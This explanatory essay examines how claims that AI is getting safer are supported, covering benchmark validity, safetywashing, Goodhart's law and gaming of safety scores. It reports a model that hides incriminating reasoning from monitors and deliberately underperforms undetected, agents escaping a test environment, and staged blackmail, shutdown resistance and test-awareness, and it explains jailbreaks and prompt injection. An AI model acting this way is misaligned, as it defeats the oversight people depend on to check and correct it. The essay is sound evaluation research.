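# Justifying claims that AI is getting safer from many kinds of evidence

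## What a claim that AI is getting safer says

AI companies often announce that their systems have become safer, usually on the day they release a new model. Governments make similar statements about the industries they oversee. A progress claim is a statement that an AI system, developer or industry is safer than an earlier one in a named respect. Most such claims now concern large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write code. Many of these models also work as agents, which means they carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

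A claim that AI is getting safer can mean that models less often help people build weapons or break into networks, that they do less damage by accident, or that they keep more closely to what their developers and users intend, a property researchers call alignment. A model can improve in one of these senses and get worse in another, and no single instrument measures all three, so supporting a claim of progress requires several kinds of evidence.

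### The kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, run on many models. HarmBench, for instance, consists of harmful requests, and a model scores well by not complying. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons over time. But the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warns of persistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably in real work.

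A capability test measures how well a model can do something, often something dangerous, when testers push it to do its best. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own rules for dangerous abilities. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is evidence of how bad a failure could be, but hardly any evidence of how often failures happen.

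Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make a system behave harmfully. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended harmful behaviour. Two common attacks are the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read.

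In an automated audit, one AI model probes another across many scenarios and a third scores the result. Anthropic runs an "automated alignment assessment" that compares the behaviour of its Claude models with the Constitution it has published for them.

Monitoring means having people or other models check what a system does in actual use. An incident record collects reports of things that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI had built broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

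Interpretability researchers look in a model's internal computations for signs that it is, for example, concealing something. This is the least mature kind of evidence. Anthropic reports high confidence that it can meet its other goals for checking Claude against the Constitution, but only moderate confidence for the interpretability part, which may take longer than release dates allow.

Trials with human participants measure what people do with a model. In an uplift study, researchers test how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, typically by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools.

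### The four parts of a progress claim

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. The company calls it its safest model to date, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Fox Business that it was the company's "most aligned model ever". A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, goes further and calls it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

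Nobody can test these sentences as written, because a progress claim is testable only when it names a property, the thing compared, a baseline and the conditions of use.

The property comes first because a single release can improve on one property and get worse on another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks and prompt injection better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stays more reliably within its authorised scope. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. Astra is therefore safer against jailbreaks but less safe in terms of monitorability, and calling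 it the "safest model to date" depends on an unstated judgement about how to weigh the two.

A claim that AI is getting safer can be about a bare model, a product, a company or a whole industry. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines models with other components such as content filters and is what the public uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, including the model's own alignment, confinement to closed test environments, safeguards that block harmful output, and monitoring. However, most of OpenAI's published jailbreak scores come from the bare model.

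The distinction mattered that same month, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance, then adjusted where the model refuses high-risk requests and applied its "strongest safeguards yet". Quite possibly the model itself became easier to jailbreak while the safeguards made the product safer overall.

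A claim that a company is getting safer covers its conduct as well as its software. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers, found that five leading firms had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A firm could raise its grade without changing how its models behave. A claim about the whole industry must also cover the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and describe their safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

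The baseline is the earlier model, version or state with which the new one is compared, and it is easy to get wrong by accident. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests at release, OpenAI cautions that graders, policies and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in older cards. Some of Astra's lead on the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts must also come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI generated them with attacker programs instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it says that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are therefore to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This addresses the worry that Astra had simply learned the attacker's habits, but those prompts were still designed to break the earlier models. OpenAI's second test, in which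 held-out attackers adapt to each reply over several turns, is better evidence for the comparison.

Conditions of use cover the rest: the tools a model has, the people or programs it faces, the difficulty of the requests, and the number of tries an attacker gets. For example, OpenAI reports that the share of prompt injection attacks Astra withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that failures per attack fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If an attacker gets 100 tries, and we assume for simplicity that each try is independent, the probability of at least one success falls from 98% (1 − 0.9623¹⁰⁰) to 19%. That is a large improvement, but a reader who sees only the 99.79% figure will picture something much safer than a model that fails against about one persistent attacker in five. Bengio and colleagues therefore want evaluation reports to document the system version, the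 environment, the task, how testers drew out the behaviour, what counted as success, and the assumptions that link the result to real risk.

With those parts in hand, "our safest model yet" can be rewritten. Among the results in the Astra card is a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. A testable claim based on it would run as follows:

> GPT-6 Astra receives about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,000 internal coding tasks, replayed in simulation with the same tools and flagging rules.

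This claim compares serious misaligned behaviour, as identified by a stated set of rules, in Astra and a baseline model, Sol, during simulated coding work inside one company. The claim is useful because someone with access could repeat the comparison and find no difference. It is also much narrower than the claim that AI is getting safer. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, teenagers' safety or biological risks, and it depends on how behaviour is flagged. If the rules rely on a model's written reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would get fewer flags without behaving any better, and OpenAI reports that Astra's does reveal less.

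Another weakness of the vague version is that companies repeat it with every launch. In July 2026 OpenAI called the safeguards for GPT-5.6 its "most robust yet", and by November it was again claiming its strongest safeguards yet. Both statements may well be true, but neither gives the size of the improvement or mentions any property that got worse.

### Three meanings of progress

Even a claim with all four parts in place can mean different things by "progress".

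In its simplest sense, a claim that AI is getting safer means that the failure rate is falling, so fewer of every thousand tasks or harmful requests end badly. Nearly all the figures above are failure rates. Someone choosing between two models for a particular job needs to know little else.

A more demanding meaning is that safety improves by more than general ability alone would bring. A model that understands requests better may also be better at spotting dangerous ones, even without any safety work. Users have no reason to care where the improvement came from, but it matters to a government deciding whether safety research is working and to anyone who wants to know whether the trend will hold once models become more dangerous. The distinction also matters when scores are flat. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 on most alignment tests, and thezvi read this as losing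 ground, arguing that tests grow more misleading and the challenge grows harder as models improve. He offers no measurement to support this opinion, but the flat scores leave open whether he is right. Researchers can check how far safety scores merely follow general ability, but whether alignment really improved during 2025 and 2026 remains in dispute.

The third meaning is that total expected harm falls. Here the amount of use enters. Write N for the number of actions that AI systems take in a year, p for the probability that an action fails, and s for the average harm per failure. Then

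expected harm = N × p × s

Suppose AI systems take one million actions a year and fail once in every 1,000, which makes 1,000 failures. A better model then halves the failure rate to one in 2,000, but use grows tenfold to ten million actions, so there are 5,000 failures. The developer can truthfully report that its model is twice as safe, while the public experiences five times as many failures. The number of failures stays level only if the failure rate falls by the same factor as use grows. Astra's eighteenfold gain against prompt injection would offset at most an eighteenfold growth in attacks.

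Outsiders can't easily tell how fast AI use is growing. Bengio and colleagues report that revenues from the most advanced models have risen by over 400% in a year, or more than fivefold. Revenue is a rough measure of how many actions AI takes, since prices change and some customers pay for more than they use. But if use also grew fivefold, halving the failure rate would still leave two and a half times as many failures. The same report describes steep growth in misuse incidents, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, though this growth alone doesn't show whether the cause is more use, worse models or better reporting.

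The harm per failure, s, may also rise while p falls, because an agent with Critical cyber abilities can do more damage in one bad action than a chatbot could in thousands. N depends on p when someone is attacking the system, because attackers who fail try again.

Developers can fairly reply to the exposure argument that use grows because people benefit from AI, and that people would also have failed at some of the tasks it takes over. On that view, the harm from AI should be compared with the harm the same work would cause without it. This may be right for many ordinary tasks, but "safer than the alternative" is a different claim from "safer than the previous model". It needs evidence about how often people fail at the same work, which a falling failure rate between two models doesn't provide.

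### Why one number will not do

Averaging several tests into a single figure can mislead badly. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the available scores for eight companies' models on five benchmarks from a Stanford University project. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged 0.84 out of 1, which looks respectable beside 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On HarmBench alone, Grok-4 scored 0.40 and Claude 0.92. The average hides much of this gap because the two models' scores differ by only about 0.03 on average across the other four tests. These models are old by now, but averaging could hide a gap between new ones in the same way. Weighting the tests differently would help only if people agreed on the weights, and there is no obvious way to weigh, say, helping with a cyberattack against giving a biased answer. The contents page of OpenAI's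 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists topics ranging from biological weapons and cybersecurity to AI self-improvement and "blocker deception".

The most serious harms are also rare, so tests of any practical size tend to miss them. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million tasks, a run of 54,000 tasks has a 99.5% chance of showing no catastrophe. For a model ten times as dangerous, the chance is still about 95%. A run with no catastrophes therefore barely distinguishes the two models, although the difference between them may matter more than everything else in the system card.

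Safety is also hard to demonstrate because success means that something doesn't happen. A year without a disaster may reflect good safeguards, luck, or a failure that nobody noticed. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to the model's card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Sometimes a developer does have positive evidence of a problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Evidence that a model is unsafe tends to be concrete in this way, whereas evidence that it is safe consists mostly of problems that testers looked for and didn't find.

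Any claim of progress therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether each measure can be trusted to change when safety changes and stay the same when it doesn't. The second is whether several imperfect measures together can support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. Developers increasingly try to combine measures, sometimes in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whether the combination works depends a lot on how the measures fail. If a model can recognise a benchmark, a red-team exercise and an automated audit as tests, and behaves well because of it, all three will give the same wrong result.

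## Checking that a safety score measures safety

Suppose a school sets a written exam about moral dilemmas to measure how honest its pupils are. The pupils who read well and can guess what the examiner wants get the best marks. If the marks closely match the pupils' reading scores and are unrelated to how often teachers catch them cheating, the exam is a second reading test, even though the school calls it a test of honesty.

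Social scientists call a property like honesty a construct because, unlike height, it can't be measured directly. Safety, alignment and fairness are constructs too. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published two standard ways of checking it in 1959. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same property. It has discriminant validity if its scores agree less with scores on tests of different properties. The school's exam fails both checks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If MATH, FrontierMath and other maths benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should agree to some degree.

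A claim that AI is getting safer can be wrong if the safety test really measures something else that is improving anyway. General ability nearly always rises from one AI model to the next, and any safety score that depends on it will rise too, even if the developer did nothing about safety.

### Does the score only follow general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure this dependence. Their title is their word for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. For chat models, the method has four steps:

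1. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 tests of ability, including school maths, medical exam questions and general knowledge. The scores form a matrix B with one row per model and one column per test.
2. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. They computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the 12 tests along which the models differ most. Multiplying a model's row by these weights gives its capabilities score, (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' ability scores, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.
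4. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, flipped the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 0.8. The fourth step produces the safety benchmark's capability correlation, which shows how closely models' ranking on the benchmark follows their ranking on general ability.

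Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787, and they treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the SAT and ACT maths tests, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capability correlation |
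|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises what people find morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists attempts to get around its refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
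| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat back the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability or to the computing power used in training. MT-Bench, often used to measure alignment, had a 79.8% correlation with computing power. A developer could therefore expect to raise its alignment score by training a bigger model.

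ETHICS tests whether a model can identify the morally acceptable answer, which takes knowledge, and more able models have more knowledge. The sycophancy test measures a behaviour, flattering the user, and among these models the more able ones flattered more. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge are more exposed to safetywashing than tests of behavioural tendencies, although they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

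The WMDP result follows almost directly from the benchmark's design, which asks questions about dangerous subjects and counts wrong answers as safe. In this sense, a more capable model can be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, noting that people might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

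Sometimes the fault lies in the scoring formula, and the mathematics shows it. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of it is the Brier score, where lower is better. For answers given with confidence c, of which a share p are correct, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a second part that depends only on how often the model is right. Lower scores are better. A model that gets 60% of questions right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that gets 95% right but always states 85% confidence is worse calibrated, yet its score is far better, at 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation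 with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on calibration error alone.

#### A low correlation is not enough

Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, checks four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The correlation between models' results on R-Judge and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depended heavily on how the same labels were scored. It was 0.76 for F1, the benchmark's main measure, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. It was only 0.16 for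 specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe.

A model that calls every record safe has perfect specificity, the measure these correlations favor, but catches no unsafe records. F1 rewards the opposite strategy. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right in 52.7% of its warnings. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives both strategies 0.5. It also correlates with general knowledge at 0.71, presumably because telling safe actions from unsafe ones takes some understanding. Specificity depends less on ability than balanced accuracy does, but it is a worse measure of safety judgement here.

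#### Is safety gained through ability still safety?

A model made safer by greater ability is still safer for its users, and Ren and colleagues largely concede this for benchmarks that capture a real safety property. If scores on such a benchmark rise with ability, they expect the property to improve as models do, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that greater ability won't solve. They also want developers to claim improved safety only if it improved by more than ability would predict. That seems too strict. If a model gives fewer dangerous wrong answers than its predecessor, its developer can truthfully say so. But the developer can't claim on this evidence that its safety work caused the improvement, or that the model is safer overall, because the same growth in ability brings more knowledge useful for weapons.

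The method has other limits. A correlation across models doesn't identify a cause. If the companies with the largest models also do the most safety training, the effect of that training will look like an effect of ability. Rank correlations also ignore the size of differences, so a benchmark can correlate almost perfectly with ability even if scores on it barely differ between models. And the result depends on how one measures ability. Wang and colleagues used tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning, and acknowledge that these may miss the skills an agent needs to use tools and plan.

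Correlations between capability and safety scores also go out of date. Ren and colleagues tested models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind today's best. On the jailbreak tests of 2024, more capable models did somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues, using a different jailbreak test, found a correlation of 0.08 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 in a larger group of 41. In staged scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models behaved worse in a group of 21 (−0.44), but the relation was much weaker in a group of 40 (−0.16). The margins of error are wide enough that neither change is certain. Still, a capability correlation from 2024 should not be used to defend a safety score from 2026.

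Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar ability often differed in safety depending on who made them. After they adjusted for ability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in rankings on the blackmail scenarios and over half on the jailbreak test. This is suggestive at best, because there were only a few models per developer, but it is a reason to think that these tests measure something besides ability.

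### Do tests of the same property agree?

A safety score that doesn't correlate with ability could still measure the wrong thing, and comparing it with other tests of the same property can reveal this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for abilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as refusal and bias. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, then computed the Spearman correlation between model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. If the labels are meaningful, benchmarks with the same label should agree strongly, and more strongly than benchmarks with different labels.

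They dropped eight benchmarks before comparing the remaining 48. On four of the eight, the best models and the middling ones scored nearly the same. On the other four, the ranking changed with the format in which models had to answer.

The ability benchmarks agreed with one another, but the safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were near zero or negative. Two developers could therefore each report a better "refusal" score while measuring nearly unrelated things.

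Desai and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting which questions a model would get right on each pair of benchmarks. One assumed a single underlying skill for both benchmarks, and the other assumed a separate skill for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate skills improved the prediction by an average of 0.012 for ability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. Both gains are small, but they are consistent with the rankings.

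Agreement between benchmarks depended heavily on their format. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, while in others a language model grades free-text answers. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly two benchmarks would agree, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared label (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the weight of format rose to 0.526 and a shared label no longer predicted agreement. Similarly, a test of gender bias agreed more with the race version of the same test than with a different test of gender bias.

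Treating agreeing benchmarks as independent support can be a serious mistake. For example, five refusal tests graded by similar language models may agree because the graders favor the same kinds of answers.

#### What BBQ accuracy measures

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues report that its accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

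To see which explanation fits better, Desai and colleagues compared BBQ accuracy with other bias benchmarks and with reasoning benchmarks. Its average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). So higher BBQ accuracy may mostly reflect better reasoning. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had already found that accuracy on one version of BBQ, in which the passage supplies the information needed to answer, correlated with general ability at 76.8%. BBQ's makers present that version as a plain question-answering test for comparison, but some developers were still using it as a safety metric.

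A benchmark can also pass this check. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, and its scores correlated far more with other over-refusal tests than with any type of ability test. Over-refusal scores also had a strong negative correlation with refusal scores, as one would expect, since a model that refuses everything does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. A better refusal score reported without an over-refusal score therefore leaves open whether the model got better at recognising danger or just refuses more requests in general.

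#### When disagreement is not a fault

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that they are badly made, because some properties have several dimensions that need not go together. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The score is still considered valid even though a baby can do well on one sign and poorly on another. Refusal may be similar. A model could be strict about weapons and careless about private information, and two refusal benchmarks with different mixes of requests would then rank it differently. No refusal benchmark has been validated well enough to settle which of two others is right when they disagree.

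I would put more weight on their other finding, the effect of format. Refusal having several dimensions could explain why two refusal tests disagree, but not why a refusal test agrees with reasoning tests that use the same format.

For agents, recognising danger is different from avoiding it. In R-Judge a model judges records of other agents' behaviour, while in AgentHarm the model acts as the agent and is given harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models on both, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly weak model, had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) but the worst specificity on R-Judge, calling only 4% of the safe records safe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

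Wang and colleagues first thought they had found a trade-off between the two benchmarks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Claims about which benchmarks agree therefore need many more than seven models.

One agreement was fairly strong. After adjustment for ability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is ordinary convergent validity. It supports the claim that AgentHarm measures harmful compliance, but not the claim that it measures safety in general.

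### Does the test cover the property and carry over to real use?

Two tests can agree even if both miss most of what matters. Content validity is how fully a test covers the important parts of a property. External validity is how well its results hold outside the test.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, looked at how well benchmark makers deal with such questions. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were often found in alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to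 compare models. How much the lack of error bars matters depends on sample size, which a separate section covers.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which is the most relevant figure for real-world use. However, the review leaves out tests that companies develop privately and never submit to a conference, including much of what appears in system cards. The reviewers also double-checked only 46 papers, with moderate agreement. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, most of which don't concern safety.

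*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour. Thirty-four of them ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and 26 restricted the agent's tools. A sandbox is often the only responsible place to test an agent, but people use agents on live systems with many tools at once. Li and colleagues also report that in several benchmarks agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. If so, testing whether a model can identify unsafe actions is a poor guide to what it will do.

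Giving two models the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues this for attack success rates. The fixed jailbreak prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card are an example, because OpenAI built them to break earlier models.

#### Starting from the claim

Whether a test is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is a decent test of school maths, but it is doubtful as a measure of general logical reasoning. In a framework published in 2025 by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, evaluators therefore first name the construct and the claim about it, then check whether the test supports that claim. The framework covers construct, content and external validity, and two other kinds: whether the test agrees with an accepted standard, and what follows from people using its results.

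Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied this framework to the evidence that AI systems might escape human control. They took 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, resistance to being shut down and the ability to copy oneself to other computers. They dropped the two additional kinds of validity, one because no accepted standard exists for these properties and the other because it concerned the use of results. For the other three, they used a list of questions such as these:

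- Could the result come from a different property, such as memory of the test questions?
- Does the test leave out important aspects of the property?
- Do the test conditions differ in ways that matter from real use?
- Could the model's awareness of being tested have affected the result?

Three of the authors rated each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each kind of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. No study was rated reasonable for external validity. Overall, they call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses. The phrase isn't an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

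The studies of shutdown show one kind of weakness in safety tests. In one study, 16 models faced a staged crisis in which they could preserve their goals only by acting harmfully. Some did so, but perhaps because the scenario presented the harm as the solution to a problem. Some reasoned about what was good for the organisation, not about their own survival.

Uuk and colleagues mostly assessed evidence that models are dangerous, but the same weaknesses apply to evidence that they are safe. If resisting shutdown in a staged crisis is weak evidence that a model would do so in real use, then a newer model's compliance in the same crisis is weak evidence that it wouldn't. The evidence of safety may be even weaker, since a model that detects the staging may comply for that reason alone, a problem the next section covers.

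Their ratings depend on judgement. For situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the verdict was "weakly implausible". Stricter raters would have reached "highly implausible", and more generous ones "weakly plausible", reversing the verdict. The raters also shared some AI-generated notes on each study, so they weren't fully independent. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026. The assessment is useful mainly as a record of how far the tests fell short.

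Better tests may not fully close the gap between test results and real-world safety. Uuk and colleagues point out that for the most dangerous properties, high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release an AI system on the internet to find out whether it can replicate itself.

### A procedure for checking a score

Someone who wants to use a safety score as evidence of progress can check it in six steps:

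1. **Write down the claim** and the property it concerns. List the parts of that property that the test leaves out.
2. **Score some thoughtless strategies**, such as refusing everything or always answering "unsafe". If one of them beats real models, change the scoring.
3. **Compute the capability correlation** on as many recent models as possible, with every measure that the benchmark offers. A handful of models isn't enough.
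4. **Compare the score with other tests.** It should agree with at least one test of the same property that uses a different format, and agree less with tests of reasoning or knowledge in its own format.
5. **Read a sample of the failures.** Ask of each one whether a model could have failed for a reason unrelated to safety, as with Maria and John at the gym.
6. **List the differences between the test and the use named in the claim**, including the tools, the users and the attackers.

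The third and fourth steps need scores from many models, so most outsiders could not previously do them. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the scores.

If a thoughtless strategy earns a high safety score, the score is useless until the scoring changes. If the score rises with ability, it can still support a claim that failures have become rarer, but not a claim that safety work is succeeding. To support the second claim, one can compare the new model with others of similar ability, or estimate how much of its safety gain is predicted by its gain in ability. Suppose that among earlier models each extra point of ability went with half a point of safety. If a new model gains 10 points of ability and 8 of safety, ability would account for 5 of the 8 points, leaving 3 to explain.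 This estimate is rough, especially when the new model is more able than any of those used to find the pattern, because the pattern may not continue.

If the score disagrees with other tests of the same property, the remedy is to report the tests separately and give each a narrower name. A gain in BBQ accuracy could be described as "the model more often recognises that a passage doesn't answer the question". If the test covers only part of the property or differs too much from real use, the claim should be limited to what the test covers.

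Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all of the 445 papers, so it isn't sensible to discard every imperfect score. Because weaknesses are so common, it is also important to run the checks before the new model's results come in. A developer who looks for faults only after a disappointing score will find one, and will probably never look for faults in the scores that improved.

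## How safety scores are gamed, and how it shows

A score that passes those checks can still become unreliable once a release date or a company's reputation depends on it. Everyone involved then has a reason to raise the score, and making the model safer is rarely the easiest way to do that. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it as a means of control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

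El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose a developer trains a model to score ever higher on a refusal test. In the weak case, the model learns the phrasing of the test's requests and behaves the same elsewhere. In the strong case, it starts refusing ordinary medical questions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are fairly common, the highest scores come mostly from them.

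*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, which it takes from work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the score is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so whoever comes top is partly lucky. The example in *Embedded Agency* is choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the score tracked the goal over the usual range, but optimisation pushes the system out of that range and the relation changes, often with little warning.
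- Causal: the score and the goal went together without one causing the other, so raising the score leaves the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: somebody games the score. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) treats this as a question of how a regulator and the party it regulates respond to each other.

Safety scores are usually gamed when the developer trains towards the test or publishes only the best of many results, or when the model recognises the test and behaves better or earns marks without doing the task. None of these requires dishonesty by the developer. A separate problem is that some safety scores track general ability, so they rise as models become more capable, even without gaming.

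### Training towards the test

The crudest version is contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model would pass 60% of them without having seen them. If 300 items have leaked and the model has learned the right response to each, it passes those 300 and 60% of the other 700. Its score is then 72%, although it would still score 60% on new items.

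A model can also learn a test's style without seeing its items. A demonstration comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard measures what people like rather than safety, but the same mechanism applies to other tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the Arena. When the Arena's share rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same source, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain on other tasks was small. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

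One sign of gaming is a large gain on one test with little or no gain on other tests of the same property. Another is a drop in the score when someone rewords the items or writes new ones.

Training towards a test isn't always harmful. OpenAI says that after incidents with a long-running model, it paused the model's internal use, built tests from the failures it had observed, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is plausible because the tests were based on failures that had actually happened. Training for a test does less harm when the test is closer to real use.

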